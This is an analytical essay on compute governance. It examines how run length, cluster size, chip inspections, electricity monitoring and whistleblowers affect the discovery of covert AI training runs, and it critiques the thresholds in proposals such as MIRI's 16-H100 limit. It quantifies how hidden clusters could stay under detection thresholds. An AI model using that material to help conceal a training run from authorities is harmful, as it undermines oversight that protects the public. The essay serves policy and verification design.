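Updating the data more than doubles the value of the long run. Even an owner who could update everything would end up with a model that a new run could match in under ten months, because the early training used older methods. But the owner loses nothing by adopting improvements to the later stages late. The larger their share of total progress, the smaller the disadvantage of a long pre-training run.

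### How new methods would reach an isolated actor

An owner can adopt only methods they know about, but many are currently public. Patel and Han measured a 1.57-fold yearly gain using only published recipes and text collections, so anyone with an internet connection could have obtained it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a separate study of the cost of reaching a given score with open-weight models. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, that study attributes a threefold yearly improvement to better methods.

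With public weights, the owner also doesn't have to work out the methods. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a much newer OpenAI model that anyone can download. The newer model took about the same compute to train and scores substantially higher on a broad test of knowledge. If a public model is better than the owner's checkpoint, the owner can download it and continue training from there.

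Important ideas can spread quickly. According to the same essay, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model within months while using less training compute, possibly by using distillation. If methods improve threefold a year, the latest are 1.7 times as efficient as those from six months ago and three times as efficient as those from a year ago (own arithmetic). Getting new methods a few months late would therefore do much less damage than freezing methods for two years.

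The leading companies could make the delay longer. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with small budgets catch up, notes that innovations may not spread, because companies may keep data and algorithms secret and some innovations may work only with a particular company's models and hardware. Progress for smaller developers could then slow substantially, although in that model they still catch up eventually as long as some improvements reach everyone.

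Companies already withhold much of this information. METR could not publish most of its best evidence on Anthropic's research, and Kaplan writes that AI companies rarely share even figures on how well their models predict text. An outsider can learn from OpenAI's recent figures that its models have improved unusually fast, but not how to reproduce the improvement.

Without outside help, the owner would have to discover new methods with very little research compute. In Ryan Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli uses, the rate of progress for a given number of researchers grows with research compute to the power 0.45. OpenAI had roughly 850,000 H100-equivalents for research and development at the end of 2025. With as many researchers as OpenAI but only 1,000 chips, the owner would make progress about 21 times more slowly. If OpenAI's methods improved threefold a year, the owner's would improve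 by about 5% a year (own arithmetic), even if all 1,000 chips were used for research and none for the training run.

That comparison understates an owner's chances of finding methods that others have already found, because knowing that an idea works makes it easier to rediscover and the owner can ask publicly available AI models for help. It may overstate the chances of finding entirely new methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that methods which depend on scale can look unimpressive in small experiments, so a researcher with few chips may reject a method that would have improved the main run.

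Legal limits on research would slow progress for everyone, including the owner's competitors. If methods improved only 1.1-fold a year, a fresh run would need 83% of the compute of a two-year run with frozen methods to match it (own arithmetic), so old methods would hardly be a disadvantage. But the owner would also have fewer new methods to help reach a fixed target sooner.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because compute was growing. If so, limiting compute alone, by capping the size of lawful runs, could turn research towards methods that work well with less compute, which would suit the owner of a small cluster. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if methods keep improving, a single consumer graphics card might one day be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Keeping new methods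 secret would delay that for an isolated actor, but it would not take back what developers have already published.

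## Longer runs and the chance of discovery

Inspectors have eight times as long to find a two-year run as a three-month run, but the longer run needs only an eighth as many chips, so there is less to find. For chips already on the inspectors' list, these two effects almost exactly cancel out.

### Random inspection of listed chips

Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors check the fingerprints on randomly picked chips, and a single chip from an illegal run is enough to expose it. An owner might try to avoid discovery by using fewer chips for longer, which would make each pick less likely to hit the run, and Shavit calculated how much this would help.

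Let b be the share of all listed chips that the run would use if it lasted one inspection period, and s the number of chips that inspectors pick in each period. With k times fewer chips, the run lasts k periods. Each pick then hits one of its chips with probability b/k, but inspectors make ks picks before it ends. The chance that at least one of them hits is:

p(k) = 1 − (1 − b/k)^(ks)

Suppose a run would use 1% of the chips for one period. To have a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors need to pick about 229 chips per period. If the owner instead uses 0.1% of the chips for ten periods, inspectors make about 2,290 picks during the run and have an 89.9% chance of catching it. The chance is the same if the owner uses 0.01% of the chips for a hundred periods. In every case, the picks include an average of 2.3 chips from the run (own arithmetic).

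Lengthening a run reduces the chance of detection slightly more when the run uses a large share of the chips. At a 20% share, the highest Shavit considers, making the run a hundred times longer lowers the chance of detection from 90% to 87% (own arithmetic). Shavit found a reduction of less than 5% for all the shares and run lengths in this range, and thought it unlikely to be worth the delay.

A slow run also gives inspectors time to step in before the model is finished. In the ten-period example, they would have a 68% chance of picking one of the run's chips by the halfway point (own arithmetic). Stopping a run early is valuable because, as Shavit notes, people can copy a finished model's weights without being detected. But a chip from a half-finished run may not yet prove a violation, so inspectors who want to stop runs in progress have to look for runs well below the legal limit.

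Shavit estimated that inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching any run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its completion. Shavit assumed a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. If those chips were as fast as Shavit assumed, the number of chips to check and the number of inspectors would both about double.

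### Chips that are on no list

Inspectors can pick only chips on their list, so random inspection cannot catch a run that uses only unlisted chips, however long the run lasts.

There may be many such chips. According to the same Epoch AI count, 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the lower figure would be enough for 100 clusters of 1,000 chips.

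To find unlisted chips, authorities have to find the building that houses them or someone who knows about it. Most of their tools, from sales records to satellite images, work better against large clusters. The table combines the judgements of Scher and colleagues with the time each cluster would need for a run of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation (last column own arithmetic):

| H100-equivalents | Can authorities find it? | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
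|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 days |
| 10,000 | Probably, with relative ease | 1 month |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 10 months |
| Under 100 | May be quite difficult | More than 8 years |

The hardest clusters to find are therefore the ones that need the longest runs. Koopmanschap and Barten also put the change at around 10,000 chips. A cluster of that size draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel.

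They caution that the figure of 10,000 relies on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the analysis assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They do not rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips staying hidden if they are deliberately concealed, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) doesn't give a precise size for the clusters that matter, because a slightly smaller cluster can usually make up the difference by running slightly longer. It does point to a practical lower limit, since a hundred high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, and a search for clusters of a few dozen AI chips would also have to cover people's gaming hardware.

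Scher and colleagues would give authorities more time to find smaller clusters. Under their draft plan, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. Each deadline falls about when the smallest clusters in that size range could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP, which the plan would ban. The ten-day deadline seems optimistic, since Scher and colleagues also say it is unclear whether authorities can find clusters of 1,000 chips at all.

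### Searching through electricity use

Electricity data may reveal much smaller clusters than satellites can. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts including servers and cooling, as much as 20 American households. At that rate, 1,000 chips would draw about 1.6 megawatts (own arithmetic). AI training also uses power around the clock, while most businesses use much less at night. In a sample of 796 buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a similarly steady load.

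Utilities already look for smaller loads than this. Sacramento's utility gave police the names of customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average, as part of a search for cannabis growers. Parshall concludes that even 16 chips would usually be easy to identify if they had their own electricity meter.

If electricity data don't reveal a site, inspectors can visit candidate sites at random. Parshall calculated how many visits a year they would need for a 95% chance of finding at least part of a covert run within two years. In the hardest case, they would need about 800 visits a year for a run of 10^27 FLOP, 6,700 for 10^26 and 40,000 for 10^25. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so a programme of that size could miss a run of 10^25 FLOP. These figures assume that an inspector who visits the right site always finds the chips.

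Inspectors can extend Shavit's method to unlisted chips by listing buildings and visiting them at random. Using fewer chips for a longer run again makes little difference to the chance of discovery. Parshall's figures imply about 700 candidate sites for a cluster of 2,048 chips and 21,000 for one of 128, so each halving of the cluster slightly more than doubles the number of sites. If an owner used half the chips for twice as long, inspectors would make twice as many visits during the run, spread over slightly more than twice as many sites (own arithmetic).

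But for a cluster of a given size, every extra month adds to the risk of discovery. With 329 visits a year, inspectors would have a 47% chance of finding a single site of 2,048 chips in the first year and a 95% chance within two. The yearly risk also rises as inspectors rule out other sites, so an owner who escaped notice in the first year would have a 90% chance of being caught in the second (own arithmetic).

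These results apply to a government that searches its own territory and trusts its own electricity data. They apply much less to a country whose government is running the hidden project. For verification between countries, Scher and colleagues consider electricity monitoring useful only for clusters of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. Electricity use will also become a weaker clue as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so a cluster of the same speed built two years later would draw about 40% as much power (own arithmetic). An owner limited to old chips would not benefit.

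### More months or more chips

Random visits are only one way to discover a hidden run. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman of MIRI describes two opposing effects of run length on the overall risk. A longer run gives investigators and potential whistleblowers more time to expose it, but a faster run needs more sites, attracts more attention and costs more. Rahman expects that some evaders, including those training the most capable models, would choose long runs.

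Which effect is stronger depends on how the monthly risk of discovery changes with the size of the cluster. Suppose a cluster of 4,000 chips has a 3% chance of discovery each month. The table compares three ways to do the same 24,000 chip-months of training (own arithmetic; the 3% is purely illustrative):

| How monthly risk depends on size | 4,000 chips for 6 months | 2,000 chips for 1 year | 1,000 chips for 2 years |
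|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3% | 17% | 31% | 52% |
| 1% at any size, plus a part proportional to chips | 17% | 22% | 30% |
| Proportional to chips | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Falls to a third with each halving | 17% | 11% | 8% |

The last row may describe clusters around the size at which satellites can no longer detect them. Going from 10,000 chips to 1,000 takes away one of the authorities' best tools, so the monthly risk of discovery could fall by more than a factor of ten.

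Among smaller clusters, discovery depends more on people and purchases. Some of this risk is proportional to the number of chips, because an owner who buys fewer chips leaves fewer sales records. Those purchases happen once, however long the run lasts. But a cluster of any size needs a building, electricity and skilled staff, and over two years some of those staff may leave, fall out with the owner or have second thoughts. A long run on ageing chips also needs repairs, and Scher and colleagues want investigators to watch the chip repair trade. For a cluster of about 1,000 chips, the second row therefore seems the most realistic, which would make a longer run somewhat riskier.

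Governments can increase the chance that insiders report a hidden training run by paying for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty, and the US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman expects whistleblower programmes to be highly effective against private groups but not against states, since a government can't easily reach insiders in another state's project.

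Estimates of the monthly risk are still very uncertain. The team behind Plan A, the proposal that relies on monitoring large clusters, has modelled covert projects, but *additional research for plan a* reports that the team's members had different intuitions about them and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

### How discovery limits run length

An owner with a fixed stock of chips can't add more to finish sooner, so a longer run means more months at risk of discovery. If that risk is 3% a month, a cluster of 1,000 H100s would have a 26% chance of being discovered during the ten months it needs to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a 95% chance during the eight years it needs to reach 10^26. For the eight-year run to have even odds of staying hidden, the monthly risk would have to be about 0.7% (own arithmetic).

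The risk of discovery also shortens the best run for an owner who wants the most capable model by a given date. Suppose that discovery costs the owner everything and that the chips are at risk only while they are training. If λ is the yearly rate of discovery, the best run length falls from 1/g to:

L = 1/(g + λ)

A 3% monthly risk of discovery gives λ of about 0.37 a year. If methods improve threefold a year, this risk shortens the best run length only from 11 months to eight. If an agreement slows that improvement to 1.1-fold a year, the risk shortens the best length from more than ten years to 26 months (own arithmetic) and becomes the main limit on run length. But if idle chips are just as easy to find as working ones, the owner gains no safety by waiting, and the best length is still 1/g.

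Whether anyone would attempt such a run depends on the penalty too. Parshall uses a rule from the theory of inspections, which says that a rational owner breaks the rules only if:

chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the penalty is as large as the gain, the owner will accept a risk of discovery of up to 50%. At 3% a month, that rules out runs longer than about 23 months. An owner who values the model at nine times the penalty will accept a risk of up to 90% and could plan a run of just over six years (own arithmetic). A government that believes a powerful model would secure its future might well value it that highly.

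### Evidence from other covert programmes

Nuclear inspections show a similar contrast between listed and unlisted sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failures in the systems that verified treaties such as START, which limited American and Soviet missiles. Those systems caught the few known attempts at serious violations. The international safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons did worse, especially before the 1990s, because inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Even so, each of the weapons programmes behind those undeclared facilities was either discovered by other countries or abandoned before it produced a weapon.

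This is mildly encouraging for authorities looking for hidden chips, since it suggests that a slow project can be discovered even when routine inspections miss it. But a nuclear weapons programme involves large industrial plants and many years of work, while a covert training run could be over within a year. The record also omits undetected violations, so it can't provide a reliable monthly risk of discovery for AI projects.

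Hidden cannabis farms in British Columbia were closer in size to a small AI cluster. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were stealing electricity at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. By the early 2010s they were taking about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. The utility, BC Hydro, then began comparing the power it sent down each line with the total on its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

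Growers who had been safe for years became much easier to find once the utility changed its methods. The owner of a multi-year training run would face the same danger, because search methods could improve long before the run finished. If governments also tracked every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow, and investigators could concentrate on the chips still missing.

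## Run-length assumptions in proposed rules

Most legal limits on AI training apply to a run's total compute, but inspectors searching for hidden hardware look for chips. To decide how small a cluster they need to worry about, they have to assume how long its owner would keep a run going:

smallest cluster that matters = compute limit ÷ (peak speed of each chip × utilisation × longest run length)

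The table gives the number of H100s at 40% utilisation for three run lengths from the literature (chip counts are own arithmetic):

| Longest run assumed | Basis | H100s for 10^24 FLOP | H100s for 10^25 FLOP | H100s for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | Rahman, recent growth rates | 210 | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| 8.6 months | Epoch AI, chips and methods improving | 110 | 1,100 | 11,000 |
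| 740 days | Rahman, growth slowed by an agreement | 40 | 400 | 4,000 |

Regulators enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP could ignore a cluster of 1,000 H100s if they expect no run to last longer than 4.5 months, but not if they expect two-year runs.

The formula also shows which compute limits a government can enforce with the detection tools it has. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably find only clusters above roughly 10,000 H100s. A hidden cluster just below that size could perform 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 4.5 months and 2.5 × 10^26 in 740 days (own arithmetic). A government with only satellites could therefore enforce California's threshold against owners who train for a few months but not against those who train for two years, and it could not enforce the EU's threshold in either case.

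### Run lengths implied by other rules

Any rule that limits both compute and cluster size implies a run length, even if its drafters didn't choose one. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the order's separate reporting threshold for clusters, set at 10^20 operations per second. A cluster that size has about 100,000 H100s and could perform 10^26 operations in a month at 40% utilisation. A cluster a tenth as large could do the same in ten months while staying below the cluster threshold (own arithmetic). The order therefore depended on developers to report their own runs, and nobody tested how accurate those reports would be if a developer wanted to cheat. A later order revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025.

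*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is much more cautious. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it would require licences above 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 operations per second. If the speed threshold applies to clusters, it corresponds to about 100 H100s, which would take eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP (own arithmetic).

However, not all speed limits apply to clusters. *How to not build AGI*, part of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes caps of 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 operations per second. The second cap limits how fast an AI system may run when it produces output, so dividing the first cap by the second doesn't give a training time.

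Definitions based on both chips and months can also leave a gap for long runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls a cluster large-scale if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, and calls compute use large-scale if thousands of such chips could do it in multiple months. A run on 250 H100s for two years uses as much compute as one on 2,000 for three months (own arithmetic). The 250-chip run could count as large-scale compute use even though its cluster would not be large-scale.

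*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends limiting how many chips can work together, but only alongside rules that track or limit total compute over time.

### The 16-chip limit

The MIRI draft has the lowest cluster limit of these proposals and the most explicit reasoning about run length. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and submit it to monitoring. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training runs begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. They conclude that people could use undeclared chips for small runs but that using them for banned runs would be impractical.

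These times assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, which gives 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the same chips perform 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed they need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24 (own arithmetic). The draft generally counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so an owner who switched to 8-bit would reach the legal limit sooner. It makes sense for drafters to plan for the faster case, because a rule that assumed five years would fail if an owner trained efficiently.

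Run length was only one reason for setting the limit at 16 H100-equivalents. The drafters also wanted to leave hobbyists alone, and 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. They expected smaller clusters to be even harder to find, though they accept that the limit might have to fall to eight. Because the limit is set in computing power, it equals fewer chips as chips get faster. It is now about seven of the chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems (own arithmetic).

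In a post explaining its thresholds, MIRI writes that a 730-day run on 16 H100s "would be unprecedentedly long and might be detected". The claim about length is well supported, since the longest published runs lasted less than a year. The claim about detection is weaker, because MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably. Owning 16 H100s would also be legal without a declaration, so the owner would only have to hide what the chips were doing. An inspector who found the chips through their electricity use would still have to show that they were training a banned model.

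The two-year estimate also does not apply to every limit in the draft. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would be illegal above 10^23 FLOP. On the drafters' assumptions, 16 H100s would reach that limit in 73 days. At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, they would take six months (own arithmetic), which is still within the range of ordinary commercial runs. The drafters therefore cannot rely on owners being unwilling to wait long enough to exceed this lower limit.

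### The 740-day estimate

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman needed a maximum run length for a developer who breaks the agreement, and took it from the formula of Sevilla and colleagues. At recent growth rates, the answer is 4.5 months. But the agreement would slow the whole field, so Rahman corresponded with its authors and settled on yearly growth of 6% in chip performance per dollar, 50% in the efficiency of methods and 3% in investment:

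L = 1/(ln 1.06 + ln 1.50 + ln 1.03) = 1/(0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) = 2.03 years, or 740 days

The drafters want to completely stop progress in chips and methods. Rahman considers a partial slowdown more realistic and assumes investment would grow only as fast as the economy.

Progress in methods makes up more than four-fifths of the total growth rate, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how well a ban on AI research would work. If methods still doubled in efficiency every year, the longest worthwhile run would last 15 months. If they improved by 10% a year, it would last five and a half years, and if they stopped improving, it would last more than 11 years (own arithmetic). Rahman expects weaker regulation to produce run lengths between 4.5 months and 740 days (about two years).

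The hardware and investment growth rates, two of the three in this formula, measure what a developer gains by waiting to buy chips, so they don't apply to an owner with a fixed stock of chips. When Epoch AI calculated 8.6 months, it left out the investment rate but kept the hardware rate.

Without those two terms, the longest worthwhile run at recent rates is 11 months instead of 4.5. Under the agreement, it is 900 days instead of 740 (own arithmetic):

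| Growth rates | Terms included | Longest worthwhile run | H100s for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | Chips, methods and investment | 4.5 months | 2,100 |
| Recent | Methods only | 11 months | 880 |
| Slowed by the agreement | Chips, methods and investment | 740 days | 400 |
| Slowed by the agreement | Methods only | 900 days | 320 |

Including the extra terms is therefore a serious mistake today but would be a small one under the agreement. A government that used the 4.5-month figure to look for smuggled or leftover chips would ignore clusters of 880 to 2,100 H100s, even though their owners could reach 10^25 FLOP in a run short enough to be worthwhile.

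Rahman's own scenario instead concerns a well-funded developer who buys hardware for the purpose. That developer can buy now or later, so the calculation should include the hardware term. It should also include investment if the budget is growing and new chips can't join the run. Which version a regulator should use depends on whether evaders can still buy untracked chips. If the tracking of new chips prevents that, the regulator should use the version with methods alone.

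### How a slower field changes the limit

Rahman points out that tight restrictions would keep existing chips, methods and budgets at the frontier for longer, so developers could spend much longer training a model without it becoming outdated. At the growth rates Rahman expects under the agreement, the longest worthwhile run is more than five times as long as at recent rates, and the smallest cluster that could cross a given compute limit is smaller by the same factor. Drafters who based a cluster limit on how long companies train today would therefore set it too high, because the agreement would give developers a reason to train longer.

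Even so, slower progress doesn't make small clusters more dangerous in every respect. Fast progress helps an owner with a fixed target. The table shows how many H100s such an owner would need to match a model that takes 10^25 FLOP with today's methods. It assumes 40% utilisation and lets the owner wait for better methods before starting (own arithmetic):

| Yearly improvement in methods | Finish within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
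|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 800 | 270 | 90 | 10 |
| 1.5-fold, as under Rahman's slowdown | 800 | 400 | 260 | 120 |
| None | 800 | 400 | 270 | 160 |

With threefold progress, the owner of 90 chips could wait two years, train for 11 months and have the model within three years. With 1.5-fold progress, an owner with the same deadline would need 260 chips, and would start after about six months and train for much longer.

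A short limit on worthwhile run length therefore does not mean that small clusters are harmless. The 4.5-month and 8.6-month figures determine how many chips a run starting today would need, and in a fast-moving field, runs that start later are more worrying.

Slowing the field leads owners to train for longer, so they need fewer chips to break a limit written in FLOP. But it also raises the number of chips they need to reach a dangerous ability by a given date. The second effect matters more if the rule is meant to prevent dangerous models. The rule still has to account for longer runs, or its cluster limit will not match the compute limit it is supposed to enforce.

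### Several small sites

All of these chip counts treat each cluster as a separate project. Rahman finds that several small sites working together could exceed every existing or proposed compute limit, even if each site stayed below the proposed limits on cluster size and runs lasted only six months. The time that 16 chips would need therefore can't be used to estimate how long a run across several sites would take.

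Rahman recommends four responses. The first combines a registry of who owns each chip with chips that can prove their location. Rahman rates it highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Many chips already in use can't report their location, though, so this gap would last until they wore out. Whistleblower schemes would help sooner because they require no new hardware, and an operation with many sites needs more staff who might report it.

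Another recommendation is to require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A limit on computing power alone allows an owner to use older chips that are slow but have a lot of memory, which helps in training larger models. Rahman expects a memory limit to make evasion more expensive and force evaders to use more sites, which would make them easier to discover. The MIRI draft now includes both limits.

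Inspectors should be able to visit suspected sites at short notice. Between 2011 and 2022, the United States and Russia each allowed the other 18 inspections of its nuclear facilities a year. Finding one site could produce evidence about the others, so Rahman suggests inspecting suspected sites together instead of one at a time.

### How small a cluster rules can ignore

Lower limits bring many more data centres under the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, the power of about 100 H100s.

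Regulators can reasonably leave the smallest sites alone because of how long large training runs would take there. With today's methods and 40% utilisation, a cluster of fewer than 40 H100s can't reach 10^24 FLOP within 740 days. MIRI chose the 10^24 FLOP limit because it is slightly below the compute used for models such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP), which MIRI does not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. An owner who spent years on a run of this size would get a model weaker than ones anyone can already download.

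But this excuse gets weaker as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a single H100 will be able to do two and a half years from now what takes 16 today. At Rahman's slower rate of 50% a year, this would take nearly seven years, and at 10% a year, 29 years (own arithmetic). MIRI expects its agreement would take one or two years to come into force. By then, threefold yearly progress would make a run of 10^24 FLOP equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP with today's methods, and MIRI suspects progress is faster than that.

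The draft deals with this by restricting research as well as training. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could also lower the cluster limit immediately, for up to thirty days, before the leading member states had to approve the change. A limit below 16 chips would be easy to write into the rules, but it would cover hardware that governments already struggle to find. Aguirre similarly accepts that better algorithms may require lower compute caps or make the amount of compute largely irrelevant.

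Extra compute at the time of use is another reason not to judge a small cluster by its training run alone. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could match one above it by using much more compute for each answer. This has limits because a model has to be trained to make good use of the extra compute, and a small cluster has little to spare. As a possible remedy, the paper suggests keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP for most models but lowering it to a figure such as 10^24 for models trained to benefit from extra compute at the time of use. If runs can last 740 days, the smallest cluster that could reach the threshold would then fall from 4,000 H100s to 40 (own arithmetic).

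One reader of MIRI's post suggested that superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 at full speed could perform in 27 hours. The commenter argued that nobody could realistically enforce a limit that low, so a plan for preventing superintelligence should not depend on one. If the commenter is right about the compute, the length of training runs would no longer offer protection, even against someone with one chip.
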